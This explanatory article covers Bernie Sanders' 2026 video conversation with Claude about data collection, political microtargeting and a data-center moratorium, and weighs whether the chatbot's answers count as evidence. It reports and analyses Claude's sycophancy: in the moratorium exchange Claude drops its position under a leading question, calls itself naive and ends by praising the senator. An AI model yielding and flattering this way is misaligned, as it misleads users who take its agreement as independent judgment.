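# Bernie Sanders' video conversation with Claude about AI, data and democracy

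## The senator, the chatbot and the making of the video

On 19 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, posted a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot. He asks what data companies collect about Americans, how this affects privacy and democracy, and whether the country should pause building AI data centers. Claude at first favors narrower rules on data centers, then agrees with Sanders after he objects. Millions of people watched the video. Some took it as a plain account of a real danger, while others thought it showed only that a chatbot agrees with whoever is asking.

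### Sanders on AI

Sanders was 84 when he made the video. He sits with the Democrats in the Senate and is the ranking member (the senior member on the minority side) of its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. He used that position to investigate AI in 2025, and in October, as International Business Times UK noted, he published a report warning that a "handful of oligarchs" were deploying the technology to concentrate power. In a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he estimated that AI would replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 89% of fast-food workers and 64% of accountants.

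Sanders worries mainly about whether workers or owners will collect the gains from AI, which he called "neither good nor bad" in the Gizmodo interview *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*. He wanted workers to take their share as a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. With little prompting, he also raised the fear among some experts that people will lose control of the technology altogether.

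Sanders had already raised privacy, the subject of the March video, in his Guardian op-ed, where he expressed the same view of it. Much of the op-ed consists of questions that he and his staff meant to answer for Congress. One is whether every phone call, email and text will end up in the hands of the people who own AI, and he asked how a democracy could survive that.

On 16 December 2025, Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. He was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). In a post on X that Futurism reproduced, he wrote that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

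In February 2026 he took the proposal to California. He met technology executives, whom he declined to name, and then spoke at Stanford University with Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley. Gambino, in *‘Slow this thing down’*, reported that Sanders told the audience Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming, and repeated his call for a moratorium. Khanna shared much of the alarm, but instead of a moratorium he preferred to "steer" AI and let data centers grow under conditions on renewable energy and water use. A month later Sanders had a fairly similar disagreement with Claude, which, unlike Khanna, changed its position during the conversation.

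Sanders had also filmed conversations about AI with people before he filmed one with a chatbot. He held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI. He then spoke with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jeffrey Ladish and Nate Soares, four researchers who warn that AI smarter than people could end in catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called a video of Sanders with Ladish viral and described Ladish's appearances as part of a wider push by people in AI safety to reach a mass audience, partly through influencers.

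Sanders has gone much further since the privacy video with Claude. Within a week of it, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a moratorium bill. In September 2026 he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described as a first for a prominent American politician. In December he called AI a national emergency, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

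### What Claude is, and how it produces an answer

Anthropic develops Claude, a large language model, and sells access to it to the public by subscription and to software developers through a programming interface (an API). To make a large language model, engineers take a very large body of text and adjust billions of numbers inside a program until it gets good at predicting what comes next in a text. Then they train it further, partly on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a question helpfully instead of, for example, adding more questions.

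Take the moment when Sanders asks why companies collect all this information. What happens is roughly this:

1. The app on the phone turns his speech into text and adds it to the end of the conversation so far. That conversation still includes his opening line, in which he introduces himself as Senator Bernie Sanders.
2. The model processes the whole text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) "Money" might get a high probability here, "advertising" a lower one, and "giraffe" practically none.
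3. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.
4. The model runs again on the slightly longer text, and so on, until the answer is complete.
5. A speech program reads the answer aloud.

In the video, Claude answered, "Money, Senator, it's fundamentally about profit." It called him "Senator" because Sanders had used the word a few lines earlier.

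Claude has no access to Anthropic's contracts, server logs or internal email. If someone asks it how companies profile people, its answer draws on what journalists, academics, regulators and the companies themselves had published by the time the training text was collected, whatever Anthropic chose to teach it, and web search results if the app has search switched on. The answer may still be accurate, as a good encyclopedia article can be even though its writer has no inside access. Gizmodo, in an article on the video that was otherwise fairly kind to Sanders, also noted that he was not getting the chatbot to reveal secrets of Anthropic's operations.

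A model doesn't come with reliable knowledge of itself, so Anthropic supplies some of the basics in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the audience of a video never sees. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps, and the one for Claude Haiku 4.5 begins with the model's name, its maker, the current date and a list of other Claude models.

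System prompts also shape Claude's behavior. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to encourage neutral terms. The system prompts Anthropic publishes apply to its own apps but not to the API, where developers write their own or use none.

Sanders called Claude an "agent" in his caption, which annoyed people who work with the technology. A chatbot replies to messages, while an AI agent takes actions over many steps. The model writes a command, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command. Gwern's *‘Claude-4 AI’ directory* lists a 2026 piece by Nicholas Carlini about a team of Claude agents that built a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, with little involvement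 from their human supervisor.

Claude only talks in the video, so it is acting as a chatbot. In Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), Mike Masnick compared calling it an "agent" to a senator repeatedly calling the internet "the email". That seems harsh, since the same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent depending on the software around it, and Masnick himself called the complaint "small stuff". Any harm from the word "agent" would come from making Claude sound like an insider who works for the company.

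### The staging

Sanders sits at one end of a long, glossy conference table. Across from him, a smartphone is mounted on a microphone stand. In the Forbes essay *AI, Democracy And The Politics Of The Kitchen Table*, Carvão (2026) remarked that the phone occupies the place where a person would normally be, and that Sanders speaks like a public servant asking on behalf of constituents. The room is dark, and Aiello (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*, described the music as "slightly sinister". Claude answers in a young woman's voice with a bit of vocal fry.

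Viewers with very different politics thought the video resembled a congressional hearing. *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, said Sanders opened as if he were chairing a hearing, and complained that he then treated the replies as something like sworn testimony. Masnick, who does not object to privacy law as such, also thought the staging implied a witness before Congress. The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* called the video a political ad.

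In the video's caption, Sanders wrote that what an AI agent had to say about the dangers of AI was "shocking and should wake us up". Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026) reprinted the full caption, in which he also said he had spoken to Claude about how the use of massive amounts of personal data violates privacy rights. The video's title seems to have varied. A student who cited it the day after its release, in Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Bernie Sanders, “I spoke to AI agent Claude”* (2026), gave the title as "I spoke to AI agent Claude". ChatYT's listing, *Bernie vs. Claude*, uses that shorter, more combative title and gives a running time of 9 minutes 18 seconds.

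Sanders and his team chose the lighting, the music and the caption, and the voice comes from the speech software. These surely affect how viewers react to the answers, but they aren't evidence of whether the answers are right. The same sentences in a gray chat window would have looked much more like a search result.

### What outsiders don't know about the production

It's unclear exactly which model Sanders used. Aiello found Reddit users complaining that he had used Sonnet, a cheaper and faster line of Claude models, when he could have used Opus, then the most powerful. That narrows it down to the Sonnet line, but Anthropic has released several Sonnet models, and they don't all behave alike.

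A bigger gap is what the model had been given before Sanders began to speak. Some of the Reddit users wondered whether his staff had loaded context into the conversation. Masnick pointed out that the video doesn't show whether there were earlier questions or what the system prompt was, and that such priming can make a big difference. The phone suggests that the team used the ordinary Claude app, in which case Anthropic's system prompt would have applied. But the app also lets users add standing instructions, and the conversation could have started before filming. Fortune's report on the guideline against unsolicited political opinions doesn't help much here, because Sanders asked for Claude's opinion.

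The nine-minute video could have been edited down from a longer conversation. Claude picks tokens with some randomness, so the same question usually gets a differently worded answer each time, and a production team could in principle ask it several times and keep the most quotable reply. There is no evidence that Sanders' team did this, but there is also no published transcript or uncut recording to rule it out, and his office does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these points.

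This matters little for Claude's statements about data collection, since anyone can check those against the public record. It matters much more for the moratorium exchange, which is interesting because Claude changed its answer. A hidden instruction could have caused the change, but the likelier explanation is probably the well-known tendency of language models to give way to the person they are talking to.

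### How many people watched

The video was posted on YouTube and X, and reports of its audience don't always separate the two. On 23 March, Masnick reported over two million views without naming a platform. A day later, Aiello reported about 2.6 million on YouTube alone. Aiello's figure is the most reliable available because it has a date and a platform, and it is also the latest that does. It covers the first five days, so the total has presumably grown.

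In November 2026, the climate videographer Peter Sinclair shared a Sanders–Claude video on his blog, in *Bernie Sanders Quizzes Claude on AI, Privacy, and Security* (Sinclair, 2026). The video's YouTube address differs from the one in the student's March citation, so it may be a second upload of the same film, with its own view counter, or a different conversation.

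## The conversation, question by question

There is no official transcript, but other people have written down most of what Sanders and Claude said. The blogger Mike Bailey (2026) counted eight exchanges in *Hello Mr. Thompson. I think he's talking to you*, a post that a Claude-based assistant drafted for him, and linked to a full transcript on GitHub. News outlets also quoted long stretches. The versions mostly agree to within a word or two, although some leave out important parts, especially of the moratorium exchange.

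The news coverage describes seven of the eight exchanges, though the seventh's place in the order is a bit uncertain. The remaining one may be a short follow-up question, or Bailey may have counted the greeting as an exchange.

### What companies collect, and why

After introducing himself, Sanders asks two things about the information "that AI collects": how much of it gets used, and what Americans would find surprising about the way companies gather it. Gizmodo and Techdirt report this question in nearly identical words.

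Claude replied that the answer would probably shock most people. It said companies take data from everywhere, including browsing history, location, purchases, searches and even how long someone pauses on a web page. (A long pause can suggest interest even if the person never clicks on anything.) AI systems, it said, then turn this data into "incredibly detailed profiles". The Mary Sue's *‘You really can’t’* has "AI profiles" here and differs from Techdirt in a couple of other small words, but the meaning is the same.

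Claude then turned to consent. According to IBTimes UK, it said most Americans agree to terms of service without reading them and "have no idea" that companies combine their data across thousands of sources. These are separate complaints, because someone who read a shopping app's terms would know what the app collects but not what a data broker could infer by combining that data with other records.

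Claude said the profiles help decide which ads people see, which posts come first in their social media feeds and what prices they are shown. IBTimes UK described the pricing as "dynamic pricing", which usually means a price that moves with demand, as airfares do. But Aiello, in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back*, reported that Claude was talking about different people paying different prices for the same product, which is surveillance pricing. Vox Populi used that term in its overview of the video, though it's unclear whether Claude did.

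Sanders' second question was why companies collect all this data. According to The Mary Sue, he thought most Americans already knew the reason. Claude's answer about money and profit made him chuckle, The Daily Dot noted. *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* (Hayward, 2026), a New Statesman column about Sanders, opens with the line.

Accounts differ on who asked "What's the goal here?" RedState attributed the question to Sanders, while Aiello attributed it to Claude, as if it were repeating the question before answering it. Either is possible, since chatbots often restate questions, but the words sound more like Sanders.

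Claude then said that companies use the profiles to work out which ads will succeed with a particular person and to influence what people buy. It added that political campaigns use the same data and AI to find out which messages will persuade someone, and that data brokers trade information about millions of Americans without their knowledge. Judging by the published quotations, Claude brought up campaigns before Sanders asked about politics.

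### Campaigns and democracy

Sanders then asked how AI and profiling could affect democracy and the political process. The coverage paraphrases this third question, so its exact wording is uncertain. The Mary Sue and IBTimes UK quote most of the answer.

Claude argued that a profile can reveal a voter's "incredibly specific vulnerabilities", such as financial anxiety, distrust of institutions and social isolation. A campaign can then write a message that exploits one of these and send it only to the people who have that vulnerability, so the wider public never sees the message. In Claude's example, one voter gets a message about protecting jobs and another gets one stoking fear about immigration.

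Claude said that the two voters no longer have the same information about the election, and that this loss of a "shared reality" undermines democracy itself. This argument does not depend on either message being false. Claude also said that AI makes such microtargeting possible on a scale never seen before.

Claude's answer combines three claims, about what campaigns can do, what they actually do, and how this affects voters. People often combine such claims in conversation, but the evidence for one of them may be much better than for the others.

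### Whether people can trust AI companies

In his fourth question, as The Mary Sue quoted it, Sanders asked how people can trust AI companies to protect their privacy "when they use people's personal information to make money". He also said that some consumers put great faith in chatbots.

Claude agreed that there was a contradiction. It said the entire business model of these companies depends on getting value out of personal data, asked how anyone could trust that, and answered, "You really can't." AIDIRECTORY's *Bernie Sanders video with Anthropic’s Claude raises privacy questions* (2026) also attributes the phrase "inherent conflict of interest" to Claude, probably from this answer. Because AIDIRECTORY was condensing a TechCrunch article, the phrase is less certain than the rest.

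This was Claude's bluntest statement in the video. It applied to every company, including Anthropic, which makes its money quite differently from an advertising business.

### The moratorium exchange

Sanders then asked whether there should be a moratorium on new AI data centers. He seems to have included some of his own argument in the question, because Claude told him "you're right that the speed is outpacing our ability to regulate it".

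Claude called it a tough question with real tradeoffs. A moratorium would buy time to set up privacy protections, transparency requirements and ways of holding companies to account. But it thought "the more targeted approach might be stronger", by which it meant strict rules on data that could start right away:

- Companies would need explicit consent to collect data.
- The law would limit which data they could use to train AI.
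- People could see the information held about them and have it deleted.

Aiello quoted a further part of the answer, in which Claude added mandatory transparency and said this approach would protect privacy without "freezing innovation".

This was a mild preference ("might be stronger"), and Claude had already given the main argument for the other side. Sanders asked about new data centers, but Claude argued against pausing "all AI development". These are different policies, since companies could keep training and running models in existing data centers if only new ones were paused.

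Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to make sure that such safeguards never happen. He said Claude might be right that targeted rules would be better, but "it ain't going to happen". He asked whether, given that, a moratorium made sense as a way to slow things down.

This objection is easy to misread in the coverage because IBTimes UK left out the part where Sanders grants that Claude may be right, and joined the sentences on either side without marking the cut. The concession is certainly in the video. It appears in Techdirt, Aiello and PolitiQuote's *Bernie Sanders*, an automatic transcript from a nonprofit that indexes politicians' statements on video.

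Mike Masnick of Techdirt made a different mistake when he wrote that Sanders told Claude it was being naive. Claude used that word about itself, and it doesn't appear in Sanders' objection, which Masnick quoted in full.

"You're absolutely right, Senator," Claude answered, adding that it had been "naive about the political reality". Because companies were spending so much to block regulation, it said, waiting for the right safeguards would only give them time to gain more power and collect more data. It now called a moratorium on new data centers a pragmatic response. According to Aiello, it also said that a pause would give lawmakers "actual leverage" to demand protections before companies could keep expanding, and that the safeguards wouldn't happen without this kind of pressure.

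Claude didn't take back its view that targeted rules would be better if Congress passed them. It changed its mind about whether Congress would pass them, and so about what to do in the meantime. The point about leverage also seems to be Claude's own, since Sanders had asked about slowing the process down, which isn't quite the same as having something to bargain with. But Claude changed its mind readily, accepting his account of the lobbying without asking for a source or suggesting that the outcome might be less certain than he said.

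The Mary Sue reported that Claude agreed with Sanders about the moratorium, but didn't mention Claude's first answer. AIDIRECTORY reported the first answer and a remark about lobbying, but not that Claude ended up supporting the moratorium. Someone who read only one of these reports wouldn't know that Claude had changed its position.

### The closing praise

In PolitiQuote's transcript, Sanders repeats the moratorium question about seven and a half minutes into a video that lasts a little over nine. The part of Claude's reply quoted in the press is around 90 words, which takes well under a minute to say and leaves time for at least one more exchange.

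Claude's final answer probably contained the praise. The Daily Dot reported that Claude finished by telling Sanders, "That's why I think your focus on this is so important, Senator." A commenter on Schneier's (2026) blog post *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* also remembered the praise coming at the end, and thought the video would have been more credible without it.

In The Daily Dot's account, Claude had just said that privacy is "a democracy issue" as well as a personal one, because companies and governments with detailed profiles of millions of people have power over them. That would fit a closing statement and lead naturally into "that's why." But RedState quoted the line about power right after the answer about profit, so it could instead belong to the earlier discussion of democracy.

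The question that prompted this is also uncertain. Sinclair quoted Sanders asking whether there is anything else Americans should understand about "the threat of AI", which sounds like a closing question. It may well be the last question of the March video, but the quotation accompanies the video with the different YouTube address.

### Facts, predictions, judgments and advice

Claude spoke in the same confident tone throughout, but it made several kinds of statements, and a viewer would have to check each kind differently.

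| Kind of statement | Example from Claude's answers | How to assess it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable fact | Data brokers trade information about Americans who don't know about it | Company documents, court cases, investigations by regulators |
| Prediction | Safeguards won't happen without the pressure of a moratorium | The fate of earlier bills, and then waiting to see |
| Value judgment | Sanders' focus on privacy is important | Argument about what matters and how much |
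| Policy advice | Require explicit consent; stop building new data centers | All of the above, plus a comparison with the alternatives |

Claude's first two answers are mostly factual claims, and the later ones contain more judgment and advice, as Sanders' questions move from what companies do to what the country should do.

Even the factual claims vary in how easy they are to check. "Companies are collecting data from everywhere" is vague about which companies, and Masnick stopped at this point to ask who "they" were. The sentence is almost impossible to refute, because some company surely collects each kind of data on Claude's list. Knowing whether a particular data broker, Meta or Anthropic does so would be much more informative.

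Several of Claude's best-known lines mix factual claims with judgments. Whether companies make money from personal data can be checked, but saying it is "fundamentally" about profit also ranks their motives, and it's hard to think of a test that would settle the ranking. "You really can't" is closer to advice than to a statement of fact. It depends on the factual claim that the companies rely on personal data for their income, and on the assumption that a company with such an incentive won't protect anyone's privacy. A person could accept the factual claim and still think that a strict law, or the fear of losing customers, would make a company trustworthy enough.

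Claude's statement that it had been naive is odder. Its first answer did leave out lobbying, which mattered to Sanders. But calling itself naive is a way of explaining the omission, and a language model's account of why it gave an earlier answer isn't good evidence of how it produced that answer. The word is better read as a polite way of conceding the point.

Sanders introduced the claim that companies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, and Claude only repeated it, so Claude's answer was not independent confirmation. IBTimes UK looked into the claim and found that it had some basis.

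### How Sanders worded his questions

Sanders' question about why companies collect the data is open-ended and doesn't suggest an answer. Claude could have answered it just as directly by talking about preventing fraud, improving products or training AI models. Knowing who was asking and having just described the data collection as shocking may have affected Claude's answer, but neither has to do with how Sanders worded the question.

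The trust question is leading. The words "how can we trust" suggest that we can't, and the clause about making money from personal information gives a reason. Claude agreed, using the reason Sanders had given it. A neutral version would be "What reasons are there to trust or distrust AI companies with personal information?" Claude could still have raised the business model in reply, but it would have had to decide for itself whether this was the main consideration, and it would have had an obvious place to mention any reasons for trust.

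When Masnick interviewed Claude for his article, he said that Sanders had pushed the idea that people can't trust AI companies, and asked whether they could trust Anthropic with their data. In its reply, Claude made the same criticism, that the question in the video was leading. Masnick didn't offer Claude's answers as evidence, because he had told it beforehand that he meant to show how silly the Sanders interview was. But the problem is visible in the question's wording, so the criticism doesn't depend on those answers.

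The other questions fall somewhere between these two. The opening question lets Claude choose its own examples but assumes there is something surprising to tell, and Claude began by saying how shocked people would be. "What personal data do companies collect, and how?" would have avoided that assumption. The question Sinclair quoted, if it does come from the same video, lets Claude choose what to say but requires the subject to be a threat.

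Sanders seems to have included his own argument in his first question about the moratorium, and his support for the policy was well known. Claude still disagreed with him, so hinting at the desired answer wasn't always enough to get it.

The repeated question was much more leading. By saying "given that reality," Sanders asked Claude to assume that Congress could not pass targeted rules soon, which was the point in dispute. Once Claude accepted that, its preferred policy was ruled out and only the moratorium was left to discuss. Sanders could have raised the same facts about lobbying and asked, "How does that spending affect the choice between targeted rules and a moratorium?" Claude might still have agreed with him, but it would have had to say how likely it thought targeted rules were to pass.

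## The case for the video: a true warning, plainly told

Sanders gave a modest reason for talking to Claude. He told Bobic and Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill are learning to love AI*, that nobody can understand this subject "unless you get a sense of what the technology is about". In *Bernie Sanders Saw This Coming*, a WIRED interview, Drummond (2026) asked how he had come to care about AI. Sanders said he had looked around Congress for a debate about it and found none. He called himself an "anti-nerd" who struggles with the television at home, and added, "But somebody has got to."

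Sanders published the conversation to wake people up, as his caption says, so a defense of the video has to show that the danger is real and that the video was a decent way to warn people about it. The caption makes this harder by presenting the warning as shocking because an AI gave it, and most of the case for the video is stronger without that idea.

### The warning is true, whoever gives it

The security researcher Bruce Schneier shared the video on his blog in April 2026 and added one sentence: "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues." He gave no reasons, but he has written about commercial surveillance for many years and would probably have noticed if Claude had made a serious mistake.

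Several of Schneier's readers objected. One wrote that Claude doesn't know about the issues and only knows how to make Sanders happy. But Schneier and this reader could both be right, since an answer that pleases someone well informed about privacy may well be accurate. Another reader nearly made this point, remarking that Sanders, too, ought to be pretty good on the issues.

Even hostile reviewers accepted much of the warning. RedState granted that data collection raises real concerns, but objected that "none of that depends on Claude". Techdirt's Mike Masnick wrote that AI companies in particular raise legitimate privacy concerns, because they can build detailed profiles of people from their chatbot conversations. RedState meant its remark as a criticism, but a defender of the video can agree with it and conclude that Claude's faults don't count against the warning.

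The Mary Sue, which called the conversation "honest yet unsettling", mostly took Claude's answers at face value. It added one supporting example from outside the video, Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used Facebook users' data to target them with political messages. Readers who distrust chatbots can look that case up without relying on Claude.

The defense needs this kind of support for each of Claude's factual statements. The statements also have to be true of the companies they cover, and Claude's description of profiling fits data brokers much better than it fits Anthropic. Arianity, a commenter on Techdirt, defended the vagueness, arguing that if the goal is a comprehensive privacy law that covers everyone, it matters less which company does what. That seems right for a rule on consent, which could bind both data brokers and chatbot companies. The argument doesn't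 help much with Claude's answer on whether to trust AI companies, "You really can't," because that answer depended on how the companies make their money.

Claude could be right about every kind of data it listed and still mislead viewers if it left out uses of that data that people would welcome, such as catching fraud.

### A chatbot can explain without being a witness

RedState dismissed Claude's answers as "synthesis" rather than revelation or investigation. That's a fair description, but most people want synthesis from an explanation. Claude can explain how a data broker builds a profile without having worked for one, just as a history teacher can explain Watergate without having been there.

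Other senators already use Claude in roughly this way. More than a dozen Democrats told Bobic and Larreal they were experimenting with chatbots, most commonly Claude, and some used them for research. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, looked up wind and solar capacity during a hearing before pressing the energy secretary about canceled renewable projects. King said Claude is very useful for data but "you have to be careful with it", particularly when it offers analysis. By that rule, it was fairly safe for Sanders to ask Claude what companies collect, but much riskier to ask it about a moratorium. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, was warier. He said people can be wrong too, but AI is "wrong more often".

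King's hearing also had an official who had to answer for his department's decisions, and King used Claude to prepare a question for him. In the video, Sanders questioned Claude itself, and nobody from a data broker or an AI company had to respond.

The op-ed *AI could finally make congressional hearings work better*, published soon after the video, praised Claude as more coherent than most committee witnesses. That may well be true, but committees call witnesses mainly because they have seen something or are in charge of something, and a witness who lies under oath can go to prison. Claude's answers are closer to the briefing a senator's staff might write before a hearing.

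This defense works only if viewers take the answers as a summary of things they could look up elsewhere, as some did. The student who wrote about the video for Writing, Rhetoric, and AI found the answers "presumably factual" but also noticed that Sanders seemed able to steer them. One reader of Vox Populi was glad Sanders was asking hard questions but didn't trust the replies, partly because they thought the chatbot was trying to please the "customer".

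The staging and the caption encourage a different reading, and The Mary Sue's word "honest" suggests that some people accepted it. Calling an explanation "honest" rather than "accurate" makes it sound as if it came from somebody who knew a secret and decided to tell it. Sanders could have avoided much of this confusion by listing sources for Claude's main claims in the caption.

Elsewhere, Sanders has relied on people with relevant expertise. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, he encourages skeptics in the tech industry to speak up because he hopes they will be more credible than he is. Novak (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse* that Sanders cited opinion polls and warnings from AI experts in his Senate speech on AI that December.

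### People will watch it

In the New Statesman, Hayward called the video "political theatre", a contest of man against machine and of the people against the oligarchy. He meant this largely as praise. Sanders, he wrote, was trying to "impose a narrative" on AI while many other politicians were incurious about it, bemused by it or drawn to the money in it. Theater can help people picture a problem they might otherwise find too abstract to think about, and it can do this without proving anything by itself.

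Carvão, in Forbes, wrote of the "strange intimacy" of a human speaking to a machine, and described the video's subject as the data trails of everyday life. That subject is a strength of the video, because few people have opinions about data brokers but almost everyone has paused on a web page. The New Republic described Sanders as trying to dramatize the technology by having the bot explain its own powers. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had already used AI in a similar way, raising awareness of it with a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of himself.

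Gizmodo was more divided. It found nothing groundbreaking in Claude's answers, but said hardly anyone else was doing anything about data collection and Sanders was at least keeping the issue "front and center". This slightly exaggerates the neglect. For example, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had been calling for strict AI rules to protect children. Still, Sanders told Drummond in June that Congress had not produced "one significant piece of legislation" on AI.

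Gizmodo also guessed that Sanders would take on privacy next. On 2 October, he and two colleagues announced a Ban Flock Act to protect Americans' right to privacy, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Press Releases*. Flock Safety sells license-plate cameras to police departments. Sanders' interest in privacy lasted, though there is no sign that the video led to the bill.

In April, The New Republic wrote that Sanders' moratorium bill had little chance of passing, and that for the moment he was trying less to pass laws than to "start a conversation". By that standard the video did well, although much of the conversation was about whether chatbots flatter people.

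To show that the format reaches people a hearing would not, its defenders would need to know who watched and what they took away. View counts don't show either of these, or whether the video changed anyone's mind. Some of the most enthusiastic viewers hardly needed persuading. One member of a privacy forum shared the video under the title *Sen. Bernie Sanders has chilling conversation about privacy with Anthropic's AI agent*. They hoped it would change the minds of people who embrace AI, but suspected it wouldn't.

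A reader of Vox Populi is a more promising example. This person, who used to run a software company but hadn't talked to AI much, wrote that the video "really shook me up". But they were struck by how Claude seemed to take a breath between thoughts, which would have affected them just as strongly if Claude had been wrong about everything.

Two of the admiring articles also mention topics that appear in no other account of the conversation. The New Republic wrote that Claude described how AI could eliminate jobs, and the op-ed on congressional hearings listed health care and income inequality. Sanders often talks about all three, so the writers may have filled them in from what they already knew of him.

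### Did Anthropic's own product make an admission?

Many people found it striking that a company's product would criticize the company's industry, and the wording of the coverage often reflects this. IBTimes UK, for example, wrote in a picture caption that Claude "concedes" that the tech industry's money makes safeguards unrealistic, as if Claude had been defending the industry.

Gizmodo expected Congress to question Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at some point about how his company operates. In its view, he would then have to account for Claude's answers to Sanders, which were either bad information or more forthcoming than his own statements.

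The idea is appealing because people who speak against their own interests are often worth believing. We listen to a tobacco executive who says that cigarettes kill partly because the executive has probably seen the company's research and partly because they could lose their job for saying so. Neither reason applies to Claude, which hadn't seen Anthropic's internal files and had no job to lose. Anthropic's training influences what Claude tends to say, but nobody at the company approved these answers as its position.

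In an interview with Masnick, Claude said that Anthropic "isn't structurally dependent on monetizing your personal data", which is hard to reconcile with what it had told Sanders about AI companies. Masnick had primed it, and Gizmodo mentioned a similar contrast between Claude's answers to Sanders and to someone posing as Donald Trump. If Claude's answer to Sanders counts as a confession by Anthropic, its answer to Masnick should count as a denial.

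It's also doubtful that most of what Claude told Sanders went against Anthropic's interests. Masnick noted that the company had just run Super Bowl ads mocking the idea of AI companies that build ad profiles. Claude's criticism of companies that profile people to sell them things is fairly close to Anthropic's own marketing. Supporting a moratorium is different, since Anthropic needs data centers. But by then Claude was only agreeing with Sanders about the lobbying, although an article quoted in the privacy forum credited Claude with naming it.

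Amodei could therefore give a better reply than either of the two Gizmodo offered him. He could say that Claude reasonably summarized published reporting on data brokers and advertisers, then wrongly applied it to every AI company. This would still be a little embarrassing, because a senator could fairly ask why Anthropic sells a product that makes such sweeping statements, including about Anthropic, and what the company is doing about it. But those questions are about the product's quality, and they don't make its answers testimony.

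Claude told Sanders that people can't trust AI companies, which a chatbot trained to defend those companies at every turn would not have done. This is some evidence against one Vox Populi reader's suspicion that Claude was doing its creator's bidding. It is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's training, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does with anyone's data.

In a later letter to several AI companies, Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up, and accused the company of betraying it. He quoted similar promises by Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had published the commitment itself, so Amodei could not dismiss it as something a chatbot had said to please a senator.

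## The case against the video: a chatbot's agreement is not evidence

Most critics of the video dismissed Claude's answers as a chatbot's attempt to please a senator. Mike Masnick of Techdirt called Claude "a mirror, not a source". He wrote that it gives scary answers to scary questions and reassuring answers to reassuring ones.

### Who objected, and to what

The objection came from both left and right. Ben Smith of RedState joked that Sanders had finally found a source he trusts on artificial intelligence, and that it was artificial intelligence. His serious complaint was that the video presented a familiar argument as evidence merely by having a machine repeat it. The video reminded Taylor Lorenz, whom The Daily Dot described as a left-wing tech journalist, of an old joke about typing "I'm evil" into a Google Doc and getting scared. The comparison is a little unfair, since Sanders didn't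 write Claude's answers and certainly wouldn't have written its first answer about the moratorium.

According to Aiello, one Reddit user called confirming a decision you have already made "the worst way to use this technology". Another described the video as the standard game of "beating an AI into submission". A third generally disagreed with Sanders about data centers but defended him, saying that he had pushed back, Claude had simply given in, and "That isn't his fault." It seems right that Sanders did nothing improper by arguing with Claude, but the critics' point is about what he and his viewers can conclude from Claude's agreement.

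Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, agreed that privacy is a real problem but wrote that Sanders' job at this point "seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". That exaggerates, since the video ends with support for a moratorium Anthropic would oppose, though it did give the company's product nine minutes of free publicity.

TechCrunch reported that the video had flopped. Millions of people watched it, so TechCrunch presumably meant that it failed as an argument. Neither Anthropic nor Sanders' office appears to have answered the critics in public. The mockery continued into December, when Curtis (2026) reused RedState's March headline in *Old Man Yells at Claude. And Everything Else*, a Townhall column about Sanders calling AI a national emergency.

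### The argument, premise by premise

The critics mostly made their point through jokes and comparisons, but there is a proper argument underneath:

1. An answer is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had the claim been false.
2. A chatbot answering leading questions from Bernie Sanders about privacy would sound alarmed whether or not alarm was justified.
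3. So Claude's alarm gives viewers little reason to think that alarm is justified.

The first premise is that testimony is useful only if the witness would probably have said something else had the facts been different. People already judge human witnesses this way. If a neighbor tells a police officer that the lights were on at midnight, but would have agreed with whatever the officer suggested, her statement is no use as evidence, even if it happens to be true.

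The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is too strong for some of Claude's answers. If no company had ever recorded people's locations, journalists and regulators would not have published years of material about it, Claude's training text would have been different, and Claude probably wouldn't have put location on its list. So that answer does depend on the facts, though indirectly.

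*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a philosophical version of this point. Even if a language model has no beliefs or intentions, and so can't really assert anything, people might still learn from its output, as long as the information it draws on reliably determines that output. The paper quotes the example of an airport loudspeaker, where travelers can learn about a flight from a computer's announcement just as they can from an employee's.

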